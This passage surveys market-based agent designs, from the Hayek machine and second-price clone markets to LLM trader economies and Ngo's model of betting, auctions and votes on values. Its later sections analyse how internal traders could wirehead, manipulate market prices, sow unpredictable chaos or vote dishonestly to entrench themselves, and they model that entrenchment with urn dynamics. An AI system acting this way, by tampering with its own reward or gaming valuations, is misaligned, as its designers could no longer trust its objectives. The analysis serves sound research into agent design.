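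The folk theorem shows what the criteria allow, but it is weak evidence that agents would learn to cooperate. The agents in the proof coordinate their tests and punishments by design and do not hold auctions.

### Plans and goals

Rewards come from outside the auction, and no hypothesis can change what counts as a reward, so the auction selects plans rather than goals. A subagent with its own goal can take part, but it loses money whenever it makes the agent give up reward for that goal.

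Suppose a day of farming always earns 0.6 and a day at sea 0.5. To outbid an honest farming hypothesis, a subagent that wants to go to sea must pay slightly more than 0.6, so each day at sea costs it about 0.1. Its allowance lets it keep going to sea, but ever more rarely. If it is first on the list, it can afford about 70 days at sea in the first 1,000 days and about 70 more in the next 999,000.

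If sailing earned a higher outside reward than farming, the same auction would make the agent a sailor. An agent would need some other mechanism, such as a vote, to choose its own values.

### The hyena problem

A bounded rational inductive agent is also shortsighted, because it learns to choose whatever gives the most reward now, even if this worsens later decisions. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a post based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, considers how to extend the auction to plans with many steps.

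If traders bid for one action at a time, an outsider can ruin a plan by bidding slightly more for one essential step. The post compares the resulting behavior to ADHD. Selling a whole sequence of actions for a single payment would protect the plan, but the designer must then decide whether the buyer must resell it when someone offers more than the buyer paid.

If owners of control can refuse to sell it, a trader that starts out rich can cheaply buy control over long future periods and use the income to keep other traders out. It could then dominate indefinitely because of its starting wealth, even if other traders had better plans.

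Forced sales create the hyena problem. Suppose an action leads to a fair coin toss the next day and, a day later, pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails. A sensible trader would pay up to 10 for the right to take the action and collect the reward. But a "hyena" can wait for the toss, then offer slightly more than 10 after heads and make no offer after tails. The sensible trader then receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it loses money if it pays 10.

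Lowering its bid to 7.5 doesn't help, because the hyena then only has to offer slightly more than 7.5 after heads. The only safe bid is 5, so the agent may choose an alternative worth 6 over an action worth 10.

Competition among hyenas would reduce the damage. Two of them would bid against each other until the price after heads approached 15, and the sensible trader could safely pay 10 again. The post instead suggests letting the original bid depend on the coin, which would work but would require traders to track many details that don't affect the expected value. Another suggestion is a separate prediction market to supply accurate beliefs, though its traders might again neglect actions that the agent never takes.

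### The Hayek machine

Internal auctions with many steps date back to at least the 1980s, when John Holland designed systems in which simple rules bid for the right to act and paid whichever rules had acted before them. Many rules could be active at once and share a reward, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it did harm. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes an alternative called Hayek, after the economist. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives a fuller account of a later version.

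The Hayek machine is a population of small programs, each with its own wealth. Before each step, every program simulates what it would do and estimates the value of the result. It bids this estimate, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder buys the whole world from the previous winner, acts on it, and collects any reward along with the next winner's payment. A program can therefore earn money without receiving a reward, by leaving the world in a state that another program will buy for more than it paid.

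Baum and Durdanovic recorded the bids in one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one car out. The solution earned a reward of 13.

| Program | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

A1198 won the last two auctions, so it paid its final bid to itself. It lost money on this puzzle because it bid slightly too much, but it was making a profit on others.

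Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits. The machine removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital, and taxes programs slightly for the computing time they use.

These rules rest on two principles: every part of the world has an owner who can't be forced to sell, and trades between programs neither create nor destroy money. Owners protect their property by outbidding everyone else, which costs them nothing because they pay themselves. A hyena could therefore steal from an owner only if the owner had not noticed how the coin landed. If programs make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward from the world.

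The main test was a version of blocks world in which the machine had to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks. It received a reward only when it finished and declared that it was done. The best run solved almost 90 percent of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, using a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks. Without that function, the machine could solve problems with stacks of about 50 blocks. None of the other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could solve problems with more than 8 blocks, even with the function.

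The population settled into a thousand or more programs doing three kinds of job, and none took over. A few cleaners removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand stackers added correct ones, and closers declared the job done. Cleaners bid a fixed amount, so they won the early auctions, when few blocks were correct. Stackers' bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so they won later. On large problems, hundreds of programs acted in turn.

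The machine was less successful on other puzzles. It solved about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube before its progress stopped. On Rush Hour, its best run solved 9 of the 40 original puzzles, usually with two to five programs working together on each.

Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happened when they broke their own rules. When they chose the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, the machine never solved problems with more than six blocks. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed, leaving nearly random programs. When money could enter from outside, for example as capital for new programs, the programs learned to collect it and stopped cooperating on the puzzles.

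This last failure is less of a problem for the allowances of Oesterheld and colleagues. These allowances are also money from outside, but unlike rewards, they shrink over time. After 1,000 rounds they add less than 0.002 per round to the whole economy, so programs could gain very little by relying on them.

### Second-price auctions and clones

The Hayek machine worked in practice, but Baum and Durdanovic had no proof that its programs would learn to bid correctly. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave a partial proof using Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a single auction of this kind, a trader can't do better than bid exactly what the item is worth to it.

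Suppose each winner sells control to the next, and the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. A buyer without close competitors can then bid far too much at no cost, which inflates the value of every earlier step. Overbidding can also keep the worse trader in control. If one trader values control at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, because the first pays nothing and the second would have to pay 100 to win.

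Chang and colleagues gave every trader a clone that can perform the same action. If both bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. They proved that no trader can then gain by bidding dishonestly, and that honest bids lead to the best possible sequence of actions. The proof does not guarantee that traders will learn to bid this way.

In the tests, the traders learned to bid by reinforcement learning, each adjusting its bids to increase its profit. One test was a chain of six states with a reward of 0.8 only at the far end. Without clones, no version of the market found the best policy. In some versions the bids fell almost to zero, so traders early in the chain earned almost nothing for moving toward the reward. With clones, the market learned fastest when buyers paid, and sellers received, the second-highest bid.

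In a harder test, the traders rotated and shifted distorted images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could recognize them. Each solved image earned a reward of 1, and the cloned market averaged 0.933. In another test, traders controlled skills such as opening a door or walking to a colored goal. When the researchers moved the reward to a different goal, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

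These experiments provide little evidence about whether one trader can become dominant by accumulating wealth. The traders had no budgets, so past profits didn't increase what they could bid and losses didn't drive them out. Specialists coexisted partly because the digit task usually required both a rotation and a shift.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call all these designs deep markets, because a single good, the state of the whole world, passes along a chain of owners. They propose wide markets, in which traders own separate parts of the world and can work on them at the same time. A trader that transforms iron ore, for example, would not have to value everything else. They also suggest charging the current owner a small rent, which would make holding on to control costly.

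They report no experiments. Computing prices for many goods at once is often intractable, and they acknowledge that blindly trying out simple traders is much less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks. Another open problem they list is whether such markets give the best policy a fair chance, as the coverage criterion does for single decisions.

### Markets of language models

Two projects in 2026 built deep markets out of language models. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses traders that share one model but have different instructions. Each trader has a fixed bid, and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, as in the Hayek machine. All traders also pay rent. The market replaces traders that have negative wealth with corrected versions of them or with variants of successful traders. A newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it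 is eligible, so it is tested at least once.

On a set of mathematics problems, a market of traders limited to short answers improved from 15.9 percent to an average of 43.9 over several runs. The same model without those limits scored higher, at 51.9, though the market's best run reached 57.0.

On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 45 percent for a single model with access to every tool. The market's average fell to 48 percent without the auction, to 33.5 percent without copying successful traders, and to 26 percent without trying new variants of failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the market replaced its traders, rather than from the auction that chose which one acted next.

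Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over this market by adding a trader that could use all the tools, while each of the others had only one. The generalist multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then shrank back to a single copy. Some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members. The specialists developed precise rules for when to act, but the generalist accumulated long, vague instructions. This was one experiment in one field, and a more capable generalist might do better.

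In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) question the use of clones because identical traders bid away all their profit, so the owner of a language model would have no reason to enter it in such a market. Traders inside a single agent can't stay out, but if clones drive profits to zero while rent or a computing tax is due, every trader eventually goes broke.

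A trader without competitors can also harm the market. In a simulated translation market, Gemp and colleagues first placed one trader on each route between two languages. A trader that was the only possible buyer of a partly translated text could get it for almost nothing. The traders before it then couldn't cover their costs and dropped out, which left other traders without competitors, until the whole market failed. The hyena does damage in the same way, because it is the only informed buyer. When each route had four traders that differed only in cost, every bidding method they tested succeeded.

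They then built a market for answering questions from four separate collections of documents. Two competing traders searched each collection, and another trader wrote the answers. The market answered 73.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for the same model working alone and 78.8 percent for a larger model that cost ten times as much. All the traders that took part regularly made a profit, so several specialists survived together.

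That result depended on how the traders learned to bid. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the market answered only 40 percent of questions correctly, worse than the model working alone. The traders learned to bid too little as competition increased, because they judged each profit against the larger ones they had made earlier. A central model also helped by scoring each trader's relevance before bidding began.

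## Ngo's model of betting, auctions and votes on values

The hypotheses in a bounded rational inductive agent compete for a reward that none of them can change. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed a toy model in which the traders also decide what counts as reward. He calls it BAVM, because its traders bet on beliefs, auction actions, vote on values and merge minds. He presented it as a messy combination of other people's ideas, mainly Garrabrant's and Demski's, in a short informal post, and returned to its main parts in a longer essay in March 2025.

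### What traders earn and buy

The same traders take part in a prediction market, an auction and an election, and each can choose which topics to ignore. New traders keep arriving, roughly in order of simplicity, as in a logical inductor.

| Activity | How a trader earns | What a trader pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on future observations | Forecasting accurately | Its losing bets |
| Bidding for control of the agent's next N steps | Actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value | Its winning bids |
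| Voting on what gets reward and which states have value | Nothing directly | Its votes |
| Computing what to bet, bid and vote | Nothing directly | Its computing time |

Traders spend money on votes and earn none directly from them, so they need income from forecasts or actions to keep voting. Ngo therefore expects the agent's values to come mostly from traders that predict or act well. He also expects these traders to vote for values framed in the concepts they already use, because using different concepts would take extra computation.

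Suppose a trader forecasts what people in a village will do by keeping track of who respects whom. It can vote to reward the agent for gaining respect with little extra work. Voting for the greatest total pleasure in the village would take more work, because the trader would have to estimate something it never uses in its forecasts. An agent built this way would tend to value reputations and friendships rather than particular patterns of light on its retina, even though light is what it observes.

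This link between forecasting and values is less arbitrary than in the example where an agent goes to sea because its seafaring subagent happens to know more about the weather, but it is only partial. A trader that understands respect could vote for winning it or for living unnoticed, and both votes use the same concept. Success in forecasting may determine which things the agent has values about, but not whether it wants more or less of them.

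### A loop between wealth and reward

In the other models, who gets richer depends on something the traders can't control. Kelly bettors can't change how the coin lands, and the traders in a logical inductor can't change what follows from the axioms. In Ngo's model, traders use their wealth to buy votes on what gets rewarded, and those rewards are one source of their wealth. A trader that is good at fishing can vote to raise the reward for fishing, earn more from it, and buy more votes at the next election.

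Readers of the post pointed out two other ways to exploit the link between acting and earning. One noted that a trader might profit by taking an action and moving the market at the same time. Suppose the agent values some future state at 100, and the market gives it a 50 percent chance. A trader that controls the agent's actions could also buy claims on that state until their price reached 60 cents. The agent's expected future value, as calculated from the market price, would then rise by 10. If the agent paid the trader for this increase, the trader would profit whenever moving the price cost less than 10.

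Another reader thought that a trader in control of the agent should cause as much chaos as possible, in ways only it could predict, so that it could win bets against everyone else. A trader that cared only about accurate forecasts would have an advantage at this, because it would lose nothing by wrecking the agent's other plans.

### Whether a rich trader can entrench itself

Ngo responded at greatest length to the objection that a rich trader will repeatedly vote for a reward it can easily collect, and then collect it. The commenter who raised this objection called the behavior wireheading, a term for an agent tampering with its own reward instead of achieving anything. He thought it would happen by default and asked Ngo to explain how real agents mostly avoid it.

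Ngo replied that if the rewarded task is easy, other traders will notice they can do it too and bid up the price of control until little profit remains. To keep making money, the rich trader would have to reward something only it can achieve, which is much harder to arrange.

He also thought that votes should have diminishing returns, and suggested quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² units of money. A trader that spends 100 times as much as another then gets only 10 times as many votes.

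Finally, other traders can still earn money by forecasting observations. The rich trader could cut off this income by making the observations as predictable as possible, for example by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens, which Ngo compared to depression. But most other traders would vote to give the dark room a very low reward, so the strategy would work only for a trader that already had a large share of the wealth.

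The commenter accepted that diminishing returns would help, though they would also slow the spread of good new ideas. He did not think competition would solve the problem, because a trader with most of the money can choose an easy task, keep paying for the right to do it, and stay dominant forever, even if others could do the task equally well. He thought the only real solutions were to make the agent explore at random or to give money at random to other traders. He disliked both, and added that traders that learn how to learn might make the failure less likely in practice.

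Whether competition works depends on how much money the rivals have. Suppose an easy task pays 10 units each round and the rich trader spends 1 unit a round on the votes that keep the task rewarding. If a rival has 10 units to bid, the price rises to nearly 10, and the rich trader loses about 1 unit a round. If every rival has only 2 units, the rich trader can win by bidding slightly more than 2 and gain about 7 units a round after paying for its votes. Ngo's reply holds in the first case and the commenter's in the second.

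Rivals with 2 units each could still compete if five of them bid together. Another reader had made a similar suggestion for the sake of efficiency, that traders contribute to a common pool for an action instead of each trying to buy control alone. Pooling is hard to coordinate because every contributor has to agree on the action and on how to divide the reward.

Ngo argued that a realistic model should allow for entrenchment, because people do join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. The task is to choose parameters that make entrenchment unlikely. Exploration can't be guaranteed, because an agent may come to believe that exploring will be severely punished.

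The two also disagreed about where reward comes from. The commenter wanted to separate a ground-truth reward, which shapes the agent during training, from the negotiations among its parts, which can continue after training ends. Ngo preferred to treat that reward as a subsidy to particular traders. Humans, for example, seem to have a built-in detector of social status, which one could model as a rather simple trader that starts with a lot of money.

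A subsidy of this kind protects the trader that receives it but doesn't stop that trader from entrenching itself. An outside reward that no vote can change protects better against entrenchment, because a trader that neglects the reward loses income no matter how many votes it has.

### An urn with feedback

The generalized Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. It is not part of Ngo's proposal and leaves out nearly everything in it except the loop. In each round, one new unit of wealth goes to a single trader, and trader i receives it with probability

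w_i^g / Σ_j w_j^g,

where w_i is here the trader's wealth in units, not its share, and g measures how strongly wealth attracts more wealth.

Suppose one trader has 90 units and the other has 10.

| g | Chance that the richer trader gets the next unit | What happens to its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | Falls to about 64% after 900 rounds and tends to 50% |
| 1 | 90% | Settles at a random level, probably between 84% and 95% |
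| 2 | 98.8% | Almost certainly tends to 100% |

When g is below 1, the richer trader gets more than half of the new units but less than its existing share, so the shares gradually become equal. When g is 1, each trader's chance of getting a new unit equals its current share. Its expected share therefore never changes, but its actual share settles at a level determined by early luck. If both traders start with a single unit, every final division is equally likely. If they start with 10 units each, early luck matters less, and the final shares have about a 95 percent chance of lying between 29 and 71 percent.

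When g is above 1, one trader receives every unit from some point on. In the example with g = 2, the poorer trader can expect to receive only about one more unit over all later rounds. Even if both traders start with one unit, the winner of the first round has a 54 percent chance of winning every later round.

Quadratic voting suggests a g of one half, because votes grow with the square root of spending. But wealth also helps a trader win control of actions. If a trader's chance of earning is proportional to its votes multiplied by its wealth, the exponents add up to 1.5 and one trader ends up with all the wealth. Diminishing returns to votes therefore prevent dominance only if the other advantages of wealth are weak enough.

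The commenter's random gifts can equalize the traders' shares in the urn, but they have to be frequent when the feedback is strong. With g = 2, if one new unit in ten goes to a trader picked at random, the leader's share settles near 95 percent and the other trader keeps about 5 percent. Equal shares would require at least half of all new units to be random gifts. At g = 1, random gifts of any fixed frequency eventually equalize the shares.

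### Merging

Traders pay for computation, so two traders that perform similar calculations can save money by merging. If each spends 3 units a day on the same weather simulation, a merged trader would spend 3 instead of 6. Ngo considers merging important but doesn't know how it would work in general, because it depends on the traders' internal details. He suggests that it may be easier to start with the reverse process, in which a market divides into smaller markets, or an auction into smaller auctions.

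Merging can be harmless for forecasts, since pooling leaves the total bet of Kelly bettors unchanged. But merging reduces the total number of votes when votes have diminishing returns. Under quadratic voting, two traders that spend 50 units each get about 14 votes in total, while a merged trader that spends 100 gets only 10. A rich trader could instead split into 100 traders with one unit each and get 100 votes. Quadratic voting therefore penalizes mergers that would save computation, and it limits a rich trader's power only if the agent can detect disguised copies.

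Ngo and the commenter who raised the wireheading objection disagreed about what structure merging would produce. The commenter thought efficient agents would separate unrelated topics and build an explicit hierarchy of traders. Ngo agreed that simple traders would attend to few topics at first, but thought people tend to pull their ideas together into a few worldviews that each cover everything. If he is right, an agent could end up with a few large traders even without feedback from votes.

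Another reader drew a comparison with the brain, where groups of neurons temporarily form voting blocs. He said that a region of the cortex can support roughly six to nine competing groups at once, and that noise tends to make similar groups fall back into agreement until two remain. He acknowledged that neuroscience hasn't worked out the details.

Two traders may be too complicated to understand each other well enough to merge. One reader suggested that they could instead share a contract, a much smaller program that both can understand. Each trader commits in advance to a policy for responding to the contract's output. An assurance contract begins by checking that every party has made this commitment, so nobody has to commit first.

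Artificial traders could also buy information from one another more easily than people can. A person who has inspected information can't give it back, so sellers hesitate to show it before they are paid. An artificial trader could send a copy of itself to inspect the information, then delete the copy if the price was too high. The reader who pointed this out also worried about monopolies, because the more information a trader has, the more it can do with each new piece. In the urn model, this advantage would raise g.

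### Why Ngo would vote on values

Ngo's March 2025 essay places betting, auctions and votes in a broader theory he calls coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent is a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate, and each subagent may be a coalition too. He wants the theory to apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries.

One reader doubted that it could. All the parts of an animal survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them, whereas separate animals in a group can succeed at one another's expense. The parts of one agent may therefore have less reason to entrench themselves than the members of a society do.

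Ngo approaches coalitional agency from two directions. One starts with expected utility maximizers that want to combine. He argues that they should bargain over a procedure for making decisions, since they can't foresee everything they will have to divide. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly. His simplest example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

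The other direction begins with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs. When a prediction fails, the brain can change the prediction or act to make it come true. On this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that it is easier to change the world than the prediction.

The usual way to reconcile conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to confident ones. Ngo objects that subagents could manipulate the average. Suppose one subagent wants a room at 20 degrees and another wants it at 24. If they report equal confidence, the average is 22, but the first can lower it to 21 by claiming to be three times as confident as the second.

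Ngo would replace the averages with a prediction market for observations, an auction for actions and a vote for values. A trader that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but one that wants the plan to happen needs control over every part, which an auction can provide. Unlike observations and actions, values get no ground-truth feedback, so a prediction market cannot pay whichever side was right about farming and the sea.

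One reader proposed a market in values anyway. The proposal uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, in which two probability distributions over the same events can represent an agent's preferences. One is ordinary probability, and the reader called the other "shouldness". An event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability, so an event with a shouldness of 0.3 and a probability of 0.2 has an expected utility of 1.5. The agent could then run one market for each distribution.

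The reader conceded that claims on shouldness would pay out according to whatever the coalition eventually settled on, which is somewhat circular. A logical inductor's prices for undecidable sentences show that such a market is possible, but those prices can depend permanently on the traders' starting weights. Ngo's argument therefore shows that a market in values would have no way to correct a bad answer, not that it couldn't produce an answer. Voting can't correct a bad answer either, but it can settle on values without waiting for evidence that will never come.

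Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximizers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. He cites Critch's theorem as support, but Critch's principals bet their influence over the machine's goals. Subagents that reached the same kind of bargain would stake their votes on their forecasts, and the better forecasters would gradually gain control of the election as well, even though Ngo's model keeps values out of the market.

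### Random ballots

For the vote, Ngo draws on Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's moral parliament, an idealized way to make decisions when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible the decision-maker finds it. Newberry and Ord propose random-ballot voting, in which each delegate votes for a favorite option and one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. An option's chance of winning therefore equals its share of the votes.

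In a single random-ballot vote, voters do best by naming their real favorite, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. The rule also gives minorities a chance of winning, which majority voting doesn't. If farming has 90 percent of the votes and going to sea has 10, a majority vote always sends the agent to the farm, while a random ballot sends it to sea about one time in ten.

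Honest voting can miss a compromise that both sides prefer, though. Suppose the farming side has two thirds of the votes and the seafaring side has one third, and each side values its favorite at 1 and the other's at 0. Farming in summer and sailing in winter would be worth 0.8 to the farming side and 0.6 to the seafaring side. Honest voting gives them expected values of only 0.67 and 0.33, so both would gain if everyone voted for the compromise. But if the farming side does so, the seafaring side can raise its expected value from 0.6 to 0.73 by voting for the sea, so the compromise needs an agreement that both sides will keep.

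The losers of a random ballot may also refuse to accept the result if it settles something permanent. Ngo objects to tossing a coin for all the cake for the same reason, that the loser would want to back out. Frequent draws on small matters avoid this problem, as they did in the pizza contract.

In a moral parliament, a theory keeps its delegates when it loses a vote. In Ngo's toy model, however, traders buy votes with wealth, and the outcome of a vote can affect who earns more, so a trader has a reason to vote dishonestly. A seafaring subagent that happens to be good at farming might vote to reward farming so that it can buy more votes for seafaring later. If the subagent never stops saving its wealth, the agent will never learn from its votes that it wanted to go to sea.

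Whether minorities survive then depends on how much each vote is worth. Suppose all traders spend the same fraction of their wealth on votes and get that money back. The winner of each draw also earns one new unit by collecting the reward it chose. This is the urn with g = 1, so a trader that starts with 10 percent of the wealth keeps a lasting share, whose size depends on luck but averages 10 percent.

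The result is very different if the stakes grow with the agent's wealth. Suppose each draw transfers 10 percent of every trader's wealth to the winner. A trader's expected share still never changes, but its actual share keeps moving by large steps until one trader has almost everything. The trader that starts with 10 percent has a 10 percent chance of ending up in that position. If two traders start with equal wealth, the chance that two randomly chosen dollars have different owners falls from 50 percent to about 2.5 percent after 300 draws.

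Random ballots therefore preserve a minority's chance of winning but don't guarantee its survival. If each trader's number of votes is fixed, or each win is small compared with existing wealth, the minority keeps winning some of the time. If winning one vote makes a trader much richer at the next, the mixture of values eventually gives way to a single value determined by luck.

### Traders made of beliefs

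In work from 2026, Ngo describes agents as webs of beliefs and objects that having exactly two layers of structure seems artificial. A market has two layers, the traders and the claims they bet on. If a trader is made of interacting beliefs, as it would be in coalitional agency, its share of wealth measures the influence of the whole cluster but not how those beliefs compete within it. A worldview's share of the agent's wealth could stay at 40 percent while the goals within it changed completely.

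A reader replied that two layers may be enough, because the traders in a logical inductor can already bet on statements about the inductor itself. Ngo agreed that complicated structures might emerge this way, but thought the details of how traders interact still matter. He gave the example of a trader that does the opposite of what the market predicts whenever the market becomes too confident. Suppose the trader plans to sell tomorrow, but will buy instead if the market puts the chance of a sale above 90 percent. The market then can't correctly forecast a sale with more than 90 percent confidence, even if the trader would otherwise be certain to sell.

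Garrabrant suggested to Ngo that traders might instead see one another's trades in advance and adjust their own in response. The agent would then have to find a set of trades in which each trader's choice is consistent with all the others, much as MarketMaker has to find consistent prices.

The same work treats goals as limited changes to beliefs, which makes the prediction market and the election less distinct. A reader added that an agent can hand a subagent only as much of a goal as the subagent can pursue, because too large a goal will make it break down. Ngo agreed, and recalled a remark that one way to harm people is to give them goals far beyond their control. On this view, a subagent's abilities limit how much of the agent's goal it can usefully take on, however many votes it can buy.
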